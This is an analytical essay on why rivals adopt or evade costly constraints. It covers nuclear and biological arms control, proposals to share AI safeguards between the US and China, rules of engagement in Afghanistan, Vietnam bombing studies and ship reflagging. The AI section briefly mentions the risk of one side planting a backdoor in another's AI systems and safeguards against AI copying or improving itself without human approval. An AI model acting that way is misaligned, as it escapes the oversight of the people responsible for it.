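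Four cases are a small sample, and only one involves a simple safeguard. The Russian case also differs from the others in more than trust, because Russia in 1994 was poor and needed American money, and few people in Washington saw it as a serious competitor. The United States may have shared so much because it had little to lose. Ding's distinction still explains why the United States could help the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War, when the two countries trusted each other very little.

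### A ban on biological weapons that one side ignored

A rival that is given a safeguard can choose not to use it. A treaty obliges both sides to accept the limit, but each still needs a way to know that the other has complied.

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. American scientists could continue only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and possession of such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The following year it began building Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that hid an expanded weapons program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

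In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed much of the extent of the Soviet biological weapons program, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. The United States had kept to a limit for about twenty years while its main rival secretly broke it.

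As far as is known, the United States lost little competitive advantage by giving up biological weapons. Its generals had little use for weapons that take days to work and that the wind can blow back onto their own troops. They also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Nixon's advisers saw an advantage in giving up biological weapons, because poorer countries could use them to kill cheaply on a nuclear scale, and an American program would encourage others to try. But the United States knew less than it might have about the diseases its rival was preparing, and would have entered a war without adequate vaccines for some of them.

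The United States lost little militarily by giving up biological weapons, mainly because it had nuclear weapons as a substitute. But American trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that an aircraft could spread germs over a very large area, and the Soviet Union thought a biological arsenal was worth an enormous effort even though it also had nuclear weapons. If the two countries had fought, or if germs had given the Soviet Union an advantage that nuclear weapons could not cancel, American restraint might have been disastrous.

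Without inspections, the United States also could not prove its own honesty. Some Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating too, which made the Soviet program easier to justify.

### When inspections help an attacker

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections strong enough to catch cheating may also expose a state to attack. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns where the base is, how it is guarded and what permitted weapons it holds. A rival could use that information to plan a surprise strike.

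Rivals can reach an agreement only if each can reveal enough to reassure the other without putting itself in danger. Suppose inspectors must see 60 percent of a country's military sites to have a good chance of finding a hidden weapon, but showing more than 40 percent would let an enemy destroy most of the country's forces. No level of inspection would be both sufficient and safe, so the two countries will keep arming even if both prefer a treaty and would obey it.

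Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the United States and Soviet Union during the Cold War. These rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

Iraq shows how badly the conflict between inspection and military secrecy can end. The United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs under inspection. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but kept obstructing the inspectors, some of whom wanted access to sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal security. American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. After the inspectors left in December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days, hitting targets that included the units that guarded Saddam. Iraq's fear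 of inspection was therefore realistic, but its secrecy helped convince the United States that it still had banned weapons, and that belief became the main public reason for the 2003 invasion.

Iraq had other motives for not opening up to inspectors. Saddam wanted Iran to believe that Iraq might still have such weapons, and he doubted that anything Iraq did would get the United States to lift sanctions. The conflict between inspection and security was one cause of the failure, but we can't tell from this case how much the others mattered.

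### Why verification worked for one class of missile

The conflict between verification and security is weaker when a state can check compliance without learning much that would help it attack. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, with inspectors from the other country watching.

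A complete ban made cheating easier to prove. If a treaty allows 500 missiles, an inspector who finds one must count the rest to know whether the limit has been broken. Under a complete ban, finding a single missile proves a violation. The missiles also needed large launchers and trained crews, which satellites had a fair chance of detecting.

Inspectors could visit only listed sites, most of which had held the banned missiles or their equipment. Once the missiles were gone, the locations of their old bases were of little use to an attacker. Each country also kept a permanent team outside the gates of one missile factory in the other. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk in Russia, still built a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned one. American inspectors could use X-ray images of part of the container to tell the two missiles apart without examining the whole missile.

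The United States at first demanded inspections almost anywhere and at short notice. When Soviet leaders began to accept such inspections in 1987, American officials realized that Soviet inspectors could then enter secret American facilities, and they reduced their demands. The inspections in the final treaty were less likely to find hidden missiles but protected other secrets better. Both countries could accept that risk because they kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would not have decided a war.

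The treaty eventually broke down. Routine inspections ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. An agreement that binds only two rivals can let both lose ground to a third. When the United States left the treaty in 2019, its officials also complained that China, which had never signed, could build as many such missiles as it liked.

### An AI counterpart to the PAL

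Some researchers have proposed sharing AI safeguards the way the United States shared the PAL. The counterpart might be a chip that runs a powerful model only with valid authorization, or a training method that keeps a system from acting without permission. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could share techniques that reliably make an AI less likely to copy or improve itself without human approval, as long as they reduce overall risk and reveal no sensitive information.

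*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, applies Ding's findings to these proposals. Developers could share a safeguard through a published paper if they can describe it in general terms, but a safeguard that depends on the details of a particular model may require them to show rivals how they built the model. A company or government would be reluctant to do that with its best system.

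RAND raises the objection that AI safety knowledge may also improve a rival's capabilities. A PAL did not make a bomb more powerful, but many AI safety methods can make the AI itself more useful:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can make it obey its owner better, whatever the owner wants.
- A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can also serve as training material for cyberattacks.
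- Research into how models work internally, which aims to show whether they are safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Chinese developers with limited access to advanced chips would particularly benefit from these.

The objection to sharing safety methods with rivals is strongest where the safety tax is low or negative. The method behind InstructGPT produced answers that human evaluators preferred, so OpenAI had a good commercial reason to adopt it. But that gain in usefulness is also a reason not to give such a method to a competitor. A safeguard that only slows a system down would be safer to give away, but a rival would have less reason to use it.

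RAND considers the objection that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods anyway. It accepts that this is partly true but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. The value of secrecy therefore depends on how fast the race is. If a rival would take three months to rediscover a method, withholding it gives the leader three months of advantage, but the rival runs a less safe system during that time. When both countries' systems could cause a global disaster, withholding the method may leave even the leader worse off.

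RAND prefers cooperation in areas such as incident reporting and risk management because they reveal fewer technical secrets. It notes that the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form. Bucknall and colleagues are more willing to include technical work, and consider shared safety protocols and verification research among the most suitable areas. They warn that joint projects can still expose secrets or let one side plant a backdoor in the other's systems.

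Verification research has a precedent in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two governments used the results to agree on how to check limits on the size of nuclear tests. The experiment helped because the scientists could compare methods without exchanging warhead designs. An AI version would need to show that a model had passed certain tests, or that a computing center was not training a forbidden model, without letting inspectors copy the model.

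### American and Chinese talks up to December 2026

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who argue that such talks would also give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China could learn about the United States in the same way, which may make both governments cautious about what they disclose.

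In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts this with President Donald Trump's public position. Trump had just told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Chinese President Xi Jinping called for keeping AI under human control. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asked the Security Council for measures beyond an alert system, including a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and ways for governments to verify each other's commitments.

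Later that week Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Used this way, the term covers AI in general, including systems that do not exceed the best humans. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected the new dialogue to meet by November.

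Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said the United States hoped to exchange standards for testing large models and create a warning channel, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). Testing standards come closer to a shared safety constraint than a warning channel does, because both countries could eventually require their developers to pass the same tests. But on the day of the meeting, Trump again rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

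The day after the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described covers far more than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. However, Udinmwen noted on November 28 that neither government had explained how the new agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

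Such a promise is harder to check than the missile ban. A drone looks the same from a satellite whether a person or a program chose its target, and a person who approves hundreds of targets an hour may meet the wording of the promise without exercising much control. Inspectors would probably need to examine military software and records, which would reveal how each side plans to fight. If the human check slows decisions in battle, a country could gain an advantage by secretly removing it, and its rival would find out only in a war.

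Incident warnings require less trust, because a government can report an accident without opening its laboratories. They can help a rival respond to a dangerous failure, but they do not require either side to build safer systems or accept the same delay. The United States and China also still disagree over American limits on exporting advanced AI chips. Pakistan, a member of China's new international AI organization, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

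## Rules of engagement and military success

An army that limits its own fire usually gets no promise of restraint in return. NATO commanders in Afghanistan could not negotiate inspections or testing standards with the Taliban, who remained free to shoot from houses that NATO aircraft could no longer easily bomb. If such limits helped NATO at all, they did so by changing how Afghan civilians behaved.

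### Orders stricter than the law of war

The law of war binds both sides in a conflict. Soldiers must distinguish civilians from combatants, aim only at military targets and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. An attack that will probably kill civilians can still be legal if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the direct military advantage.

Rules of engagement are orders from a government or commander stating when, where and how soldiers may use force. They must stay within the law, and they can also prohibit much of what the law allows. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) describes looser rules from the Vietnam War, which let American troops attack a village without warning if any fire came from its vicinity. In "free-fire zones" troops could shoot at anyone, on the theory that South Vietnamese officials had told civilians to leave.

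A commander who wants stricter limits can work backward from the political aim. General Stanley McChrystal did this in the tactical directive of July 2, 2009, soon after taking command of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. The International Committee of the Red Cross reprints the public portions in the ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*. McChrystal's aim was to defeat the insurgency, which he thought impossible without the support of the population. Civilian deaths were costing ISAF that support, so he limited the kinds of force most likely to cause them:

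- Aircraft, artillery and mortars could fire on residential compounds only under narrow conditions, which remain secret.
- Afghan forces, rather than foreign soldiers, were to enter Afghan houses.
- ISAF troops could not enter or fire on a mosque or historic site except in self-defense.

Commanders could still use heavy weapons to save their troops if they had no other effective option. McChrystal also wrote that he could not prescribe the right amount of force for every situation, so junior leaders had to apply his intent themselves.

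### How restraint could help or hurt an army

Insurgents live among civilians and depend on them for food, recruits and silence. If an army fires less often near homes, it kills fewer residents, and fewer of their relatives want revenge. Residents who don't fear or hate the army may then be more willing to report buried bombs and armed strangers, which helps troops find them before the next attack.

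*Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) argues that indiscriminate bombing weakens villagers' incentive to stay neutral. If an army punishes only people who help the insurgents, a villager can stay safe by not helping. If it bombs whole villages, staying neutral offers little protection, and joining the insurgents may even be safer because fighters are harder to find and kill.

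An incident in Helmand province in January 2010 fits this account. A crowd angered by a false rumor that Americans had defaced a Koran threw rocks and bricks at a battalion of US Marines, giving several of them concussions. The rules of engagement would have justified a stronger response, but none of the Marines escalated. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) reports that over the following months the battalion was among the best in Afghanistan at finding roadside bombs, largely thanks to tips from residents. One battalion's success is weak evidence, since it may already have had good relations with residents.

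Restraint can also help the enemy. When a commander must find out who is inside a building before calling in an airstrike, the fighters there have time to leave and attack again, while the commander's own soldiers stay under fire. An enemy who learns the rule can exploit it by fighting from houses. *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009) reports that the Taliban were already attacking from positions that put civilians in danger.

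A platoon that holds its fire also accepts more danger immediately, while the benefit may go to a neighboring unit or to the unit that replaces it months later. A platoon looking after its own safety would therefore choose less restraint than is best for the whole force, much as an airline left to itself spends less on safety than society would want. A senior commander has reason to impose restraint because the commander weighs losses across the whole force.

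### Fewer deaths from ISAF fire

By early 2009 the war was going badly for ISAF. There were 156 percent more attacks on Afghan government infrastructure from January to May than in the same months of 2008. International forces had reportedly killed 828 civilians in 2008, or 39 percent of all civilian deaths in the war that year.

McChrystal's predecessor, General David McKiernan, had already responded with limits. In January 2009, NATO presented McKiernan's directive as a key step toward avoiding civilian casualties (NATO 2009). McChrystal's version was clearer about air strikes and house searches, and he put much more pressure on subordinates to follow it.

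Troops fired less after the directive. The Los Angeles Times (2009) quoted an ISAF spokesman in August as saying that close air support (fire from aircraft to help ground troops) had fallen significantly. It had previously played a part in about 30 to 40 percent of major clashes. Felter and Shapiro report that casualties caused by American, NATO and Afghan government forces fell by 28 percent in the year after the directive, and that deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third.

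The intensity of fighting changes with the seasons, so Felter and Shapiro also divided civilian casualties by the number of combat incidents. The number of civilians ISAF killed or wounded per 100 incidents fell from about four to two. The fall began in late May, before the directive and before McChrystal took command, so the directive cannot have caused all of it. Felter and Shapiro credit ISAF leaders' growing emphasis on civilian casualties.

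Insurgents caused far more of the harm, about 15 civilian casualties per 100 incidents throughout 2009. ISAF halved its own share, but the total fell only from about 19 to 17 per 100 incidents. Felter and Shapiro acknowledge that the limits on firepower also protected the Taliban, and that this probably contributed to a large overall rise in civilian deaths that year.

### Soldiers' complaints and Petraeus's revision

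Felter and Shapiro, who favor restraint, also record how much soldiers disliked it. In one case, Army Rangers came under fire from a two-story compound, and one was seriously wounded. Grenades and rockets did not get through the thick walls. The Rangers asked for a missile from an attack helicopter, but their superiors refused and told them to withdraw. The self-defense exception apparently did not help because the platoon could still retreat.

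Another Ranger commander said troops complied partly because they feared a civilian death would shut down their whole task force. A senior British soldier in Helmand agreed that foreign forces had killed too many civilians, but said "courageous restraint", as ISAF called the policy, was "a lot easier to say than to implement". Some Afghan soldiers were also unhappy with the policy because they relied on American firepower.

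ISAF did not always get credit for careful shooting, either. Restraint can win support only if residents hear about it and believe it. During a raid in Ghazni province in 2010, a Ranger's bullet passed through a fighter and hit a woman standing unseen behind him. An Afghan presidential inquiry concluded that no Taliban had been in the house and that the Americans had killed several women and children without provocation.

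General David Petraeus took command in July 2010 and reviewed the directive that summer. According to an article he later wrote with Christopher Kolenda, a retired colonel, which the ICRC reprints, the rules were generally sound, but some lower commanders had been adding restrictions. A captain who will be blamed for a dead civilian, but not for an escaped insurgent, has a reason to add a margin of safety. If several layers of command each add one, a moderate limit can become severe.

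Petraeus's revised directive barred subordinates from tightening the rules without permission, the military news service DVIDS reported. Commanders had to be able to affirm before firing that they would not harm civilians, unless ISAF or Afghan troops were at risk. Felter and Shapiro note that Petraeus treated protecting Afghan civilians and protecting ISAF troops as equal moral duties, whereas McChrystal had accepted more risk to the troops. General John Allen issued another version in November 2011 (ISAF 2011).

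The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that the Taliban issued their own code of conduct in July 2010, telling fighters to protect Afghan citizens. The Taliban may have wanted the same popular support that the coalition sought, but the code did not eliminate the difference in how the two sides treated civilians. The United Nations attributed 81 percent of civilian casualties in 2012 to insurgents and 8 percent to coalition forces.

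Petraeus and Kolenda report that civilian casualties caused by ISAF fell by 41 percent from 2010 to 2012, while US losses in ground combat fell by 22 percent. These figures show that ISAF could become safer for civilians without its own losses rising, but restraint may not have caused the fall in US losses, because the number of foreign troops and the amount of ground fighting also fell. Petraeus and Kolenda had helped shape the policy they were judging.

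The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, as the last American troops were leaving. Twelve years after McChrystal's directive, the Afghan government still could not survive without foreign forces. Felter and Shapiro had warned in 2017 that even the most careful army gains little lasting support for a government that people consider corrupt or illegitimate. Looser rules might have done no better, but because the government fell, the Afghan case can show at most a local military benefit from restraint.

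### Attacks and tips after civilian deaths

Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro looked for that local benefit in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010). Their Afghan data covered more than 4,000 civilian casualties over about 15 months. They compared districts where ISAF had harmed civilians with others where violence had followed a similar trend. A typical incident, with about two civilian casualties, led to about six more insurgent attacks in an average-sized district over the next six weeks.

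Civilian casualties in other districts did not have this effect, and attacks did not rise immediately. Condra and colleagues therefore concluded that local people were joining the fight to take revenge. They found little sign that residents in Afghanistan had stopped giving information, a response that would probably have changed the number of attacks sooner. In Iraq, they found no comparable rise in attacks.

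Felter and Shapiro cite later work that did find an effect in Iraq, though a smaller and shorter one. The median incident in which the American-led Coalition harmed civilians led to about two more attacks in a district over the next two weeks. The different time windows may partly explain why these findings disagree with the 2010 paper.

The best evidence on how harm to civilians affects the information they provide comes from calls to Iraqi tip lines. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) used declassified records to show that tips to the Coalition fell after it killed civilians and rose after insurgents did. The journal version covers 13 provinces over 60 weeks in 2007 and 2008. A median Coalition incident reduced tips in a province by about 1.6 over the following week, a small loss, although a single tip can lead troops to a bomb. In Afghanistan,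 *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing* (Wright, Condra and colleagues) also found that people gave security forces more intelligence after insurgents harmed civilians.

Causing the same amount of harm to residents hurt foreign forces more than it hurt insurgents. A force that residents regard as an outsider therefore gains more from restraint than its local enemy does, and the enemy can be less careful without losing as much.

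These estimates allow a rough calculation of when holding fire protects soldiers. Suppose, using invented figures, that calling off an air strike raises the chance of losing a soldier in the current fight by 5 percentage points, and that each later attack has a 2 percent chance of killing one. If a strike that harms civilians causes six more attacks, those attacks will kill 0.12 soldiers on average. Calling off the strike then saves soldiers overall only if the strike had more than a 42 percent chance of harming civilians (0.05 divided by 0.12). If the strike would cause only two more attacks, as in the Iraqi estimate, they would kill 0.04 soldiers on average, so calling it off would lose more soldiers than it saved even if the strike was certain to harm civilians.

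The calculation leaves out the insurgents the strike would have killed and the value of the civilians' own lives. It does show that restraint can be right when the target is a house full of families and wrong, in purely military terms, when it is an isolated building. The measured effects are large enough to justify some limits, but not all, on military grounds alone.

Most of this research comes from a small group of scholars, some of whom worked with the military. Felter led the ISAF advisory team that promoted restraint to the troops. In April 2010, members of that team found that attacks on ISAF stayed higher for 14 weeks after ISAF killed civilians. Attacks also rose after the Taliban killed civilians, though by much less, so part of the effect may come from violence in general rather than anger at ISAF.

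### Bombing in Vietnam

Two studies of the Vietnam War measured the effects of heavy firepower. The United States dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every resident of South Vietnam, partly to frighten villagers away from the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents.

The Air Force bombed places where the insurgents were already strong, which makes the effects of bombing hard to separate from its causes. Kocher and colleagues studied more than 10,000 hamlets from July to December 1969, using American ratings of who controlled each one and records of air strikes within two kilometers. Hamlets under full insurgent control were about ten times as likely to be near a strike as hamlets under full government control.

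Kocher and colleagues therefore compared hamlets that had started with the same rating. Among hamlets under full insurgent control in July, 74 percent of those bombed in September were still under full insurgent control in December, compared with 51 percent of the others. Among hamlets under moderate insurgent control, 39 percent of those bombed became contested or came under government control, compared with nearly 50 percent of the others. The pattern held after they accounted for terrain, wealth, population and who controlled the surrounding district.

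The Air Force might still have known something about the bombed hamlets that the ratings missed. Kocher and colleagues tried to rule this out by using insurgent control in July and August to predict where bombs fell in September. Dell and Querubin object that insurgents' earlier strength could also affect their later strength directly, which would undermine the method.

Dell and Querubin made a better comparison by using the way a computer rounded hamlets' security scores. An algorithm combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a score between 1 and 5, then printed the nearest whole number for air strike planners. Hamlets scoring 2.49 and 2.51 were nearly identical but appeared as a 2 and a 3, and the one that appeared less secure was more likely to be bombed. Dell and Querubin could therefore treat the rounding as nearly random. In a 1969 trial, when the computer calculated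 the scores but planners did not receive them, hamlets just above and below the cutoffs had similar outcomes.

The table gives their estimates of what happened when a place went from no bombing to the average amount.

| Outcome | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| A Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | +27 percentage points |
| An active Viet Cong political organization | +25 points |
| A Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | +9 points |
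| The local government collects taxes | −25 points |
| Access to primary school | −16 points |
| Participation in noncommunist civic groups | −13 points |

The increase in guerrilla squads is very large, since only 38 percent of villages in the sample had one. The bombing could also perpetuate itself, because when it made a hamlet less secure, the hamlet's next score fell and planners became more likely to bomb it again.

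Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Army relied on heavy firepower on one side, while the Marines on the other placed small units in villages and supported development projects. Hamlets on the Marine side suffered fewer attacks, and their residents had a better opinion of the United States and the South Vietnamese government. The two services may have differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one based on rounding. Neither comparison shows that either approach could have won the war.

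American bombing in Vietnam was far less accurate than modern bombing. Half the bombs dropped by one common type of aircraft landed more than 447 feet from the target. The evidence against bombing near villages is therefore strong, but it applies less to a guided missile fired at a single house.

### Harsh campaigns that worked

*Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) found the opposite effect in Chechnya, where Russia fought separatist rebels. Lyall matched villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it did not shell, and found that the shelled villages had 24 percent fewer insurgent attacks afterward. Dell and Querubin explain that the choice of villages may have been close to random, because Russian troops had a policy of firing at random intervals and were often drunk.

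Kocher and colleagues call this study extremely careful and suggest two reasons why its result differs from theirs. The first is that the insurgents were organized differently. Chechen rebels belonged to small local groups, so frightened villagers may have been able to press them to stop. The Viet Cong had a national hierarchy and help from North Vietnam, which made them harder for a village to resist. The second is that the studies measured different things. Insurgents may stop attacking in a village because they have been driven out, or because they control it completely and have no one left to fight.

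Lyall's result also concerns only attacks near the shelled villages over a limited period, so it does not show whether people there accepted Russian rule or whether shelling helped Russia win the war. But Russia did win, while the more restrained coalition in Afghanistan lost. Lyall and two colleagues later found that Afghans harmed by foreign forces became more favorable to the Taliban, so the Chechen result does not seem to apply everywhere.

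The political scientist Alexander Downes has collected other cases in which the side that attacked civilians won, including several campaigns against insurgents. In the Boer War in southern Africa, for example, British troops burned Boer farms from 1900 to 1902 to deprive guerrillas of food, and forced civilians into camps. About 28,000 Boers died in the camps, most of them children, along with many thousands of Black Africans in separate camps. The guerrillas surrendered in 1902. Downes argues that such methods work mainly against a small population in a limited area that outside help cannot easily reach.

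Cases like these do not prove that cruelty caused the victories, since Britain also had far more troops and money than the Boers. But Downes finds that states often target civilians when a war brings heavy losses and victory is in doubt, so a simple count of victories and defeats could also make harsh methods look less effective than they are.

Harming civilians therefore does not always backfire. An army willing to commit atrocities can sometimes terrify a population into submission, and law and morality have to forbid this even where it would work. The military case for restraint is strongest where the army is foreign, the insurgents have outside support, and civilians have useful information to give or withhold.

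### Wars between states

Felter and Shapiro do not think the military benefit extends to most wars between states. They discuss British soldiers in the First World War who had to clear Germans out of French cellars. If the soldiers shouted a warning before throwing in a grenade, a French family could come out, but a German could shoot first. Felter and Shapiro see a moral argument for the warning but argue that killing the family would hardly have affected the outcome of the war. Armies on a front line can usually find each other without tips from residents, and they win by destroying enemy forces and taking ground.

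The campaign against the Islamic State group shows how the reasoning changes when an enemy holds cities and fights like an army. Defense One's *Protecting Civilians Still Matters in Great-Power Conflict* (2019) describes a shift from protecting individual civilians in order to defeat insurgents to saving many civilians by winning quickly. General Stephen Townsend, who led the coalition, argued in 2017 that a quick victory in Mosul and Raqqa was the best way to end the suffering. The coalition used precision weapons and took steps to avoid civilian deaths, but it bombed heavily, and it retook both cities.

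According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defense publication, critics of stricter rules believe that habits learned in fighting insurgents will make soldiers hesitate, lead to deaths and weaken the United States in a large war. The article responds that armies now expect to fight in crowded cities, where basic legal limits may leave civilians in greater danger. This is a good humanitarian argument for stronger protection, but it does not address the claim that hesitation could lose a battle against an equal opponent.

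Civilian cooperation can still matter in a war between states. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's government set up a chatbot that residents could use to report Russian troop movements. Most of those residents already wanted Ukraine to win, so Ukraine did not have to earn their help through restraint. Restraint may matter more for an invader that has to govern the people it conquers. In 2003 American forces defeated Iraq's army within weeks, but then fought insurgents for years among a population that included people who had lost relatives in the invasion.

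The studies from Afghanistan, Iraq and Vietnam did not measure any of this. In a war between states, limits stricter than the law requires may help keep allies or avoid retaliation, but no comparable evidence shows that they reduce an army's own losses.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the US Defense Department began a program called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, which called for deeper planning before an attack, including real-time maps of where civilians were. *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (Myers, 2023) reported that the whole department had received instructions to reduce civilian harm.

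The Trump administration ended the program in 2025. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration also let lower-ranking commanders authorize lethal force and widened the categories of people and things they could target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made "lethality" a top priority. In a speech to senior officers in September 2025, he promised to stop fighting with "stupid rules of engagement" and to untie soldiers' hands. He was repeating an old complaint from the war in Afghanistan, but applying it to the whole military, including for wars that have little in common with that one.

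*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the War Department cut key staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Losing the records makes the new policy harder to judge. Petraeus had expanded the collection of data on civilian casualties in Afghanistan to learn how these casualties affected the mission and the troops' safety.

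The available figures measure harm to civilians rather than military results. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). That count excludes everyone killed in US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Rose and Allam's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program* (2026) puts the number of noncombatants killed since the cuts in the hundreds. Current and former officials told Allam that the old policies would almost certainly have reduced the harm. That is plausible, although the death toll also depends on how many strikes the United States carries out and where.

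None of these figures shows whether looser rules made American forces more effective or led to more attacks on them. Testing that would require comparing similar places where American forces had and had not harmed civilians, as studies of Iraq and Afghanistan did. Such comparisons would be harder for a campaign fought mostly from the air, because angry residents would have few American troops nearby to attack.

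Rose and Allam report that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the program, and that the reaction to the deaths might lead to its partial restoration. Lawmakers warned that the cuts were endangering American service members and might break the law (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth "defunded, impeded" efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*). The United States had helped found a multinational group on protecting civilians in combat, but sent no delegation when the group met at NATO headquarters in September 2026 (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

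## Constraints that competitors could escape in shipping, cars and heavy industry

Any list of industries that prospered under strict rules leaves out the companies that went bankrupt, moved abroad or persuaded legislators to weaken the rules. This is selection bias, where the method of choosing cases makes one result look more common than it is. Suppose 20 industries accept a costly safety constraint. Eight prosper, five shrink, four move to countries without the constraint and three get it repealed. Someone who later looks for thriving industries under strict rules will find eight successes and no failures, although only 40 percent of the original 20 prospered under the constraint.

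Rules go through a similar selection. For the 1974 model year, the US government in effect required most new cars to have a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement in October 1974, so a survey of current car regulations would not include it.

The well-known failures are also a biased sample, because wrecked tankers and abandoned reactors attract more study than rules that had little effect. These cases can show how a constraint fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often constraints fail.

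### How shipowners changed flags

Every merchant ship sails under a country's flag, and international conventions leave that country to enforce the rules on safety, pollution and working conditions aboard. Panama in 1919 and Liberia in 1948 created open registries, which accept ships from owners of any nationality. *Second Registers* (Carlisle, 2009) explains that many countries with open registries had no inspectors of their own and did not always hire a firm to inspect the ships.

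Changing a ship's flag was easy. An owner in Oslo could transfer a ship to a company in Panama, pay a registration fee and a yearly charge based on the ship's size, and hire a crew from anywhere in the world. The ship could keep carrying the same cargo on the same route for the same owner.

*Changes in the Distribution of the World Fleet, 1970-87* (Tenold, 2000) reports that in 1973 the crew of a medium-sized cargo ship cost 40 percent less in a low-wage country than under the Norwegian flag, which saved the owner 600,000 kroner a year. Owners also paid little or no income tax.

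Most of these savings came from wages and taxes rather than from neglecting safety. National rules on crew size protected both safety and jobs, so the two purposes are hard to separate. But some owners seem to have wanted weaker oversight. In the mid-1990s the Isle of Man, a British dependency, had the cheapest registry for large tankers but required ships to be well maintained. Carlisle reports that many owners chose more expensive flags with less regulation.

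### What the traditional fleets lost

From 1970 to 1987, the share of the world fleet under the flags of OECD members, mostly rich industrial countries, fell from 64.5 to 34 percent. The decline was especially steep in Norway, whose owners kept 96 percent of their tonnage under the Norwegian flag in 1978 but only 38 percent in 1987.

A surplus of ships contributed, along with lower costs elsewhere. After the oil price rises of the 1970s, parts of the market at times had more than two ships for every cargo. Tenold argues that owners could afford expensive flags while trade was growing quickly, but not once freight rates collapsed. New Asian competitors also had cheap, experienced crews and government support, and their countries' share of the fleet rose from less than 3.5 percent to almost 15 percent.

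Shipowners lost much less than their countries did. More than half of the tonnage sold from Norway went to open registries, but companies in OECD countries still owned about 80 percent of the tonnage that went there. The main losers were seafarers, tax collectors and the governments that had set the rules.

Many ships are still registered outside their owners' countries. According to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have about 45 percent of the world's cargo capacity on their registers, while the largest owners are in Greece, China and Japan. The British government's *Shipping fleet statistics* (2026) put the UK flag's share of the world trading fleet at 0.4 percent, although British companies own, manage or operate 4 percent.

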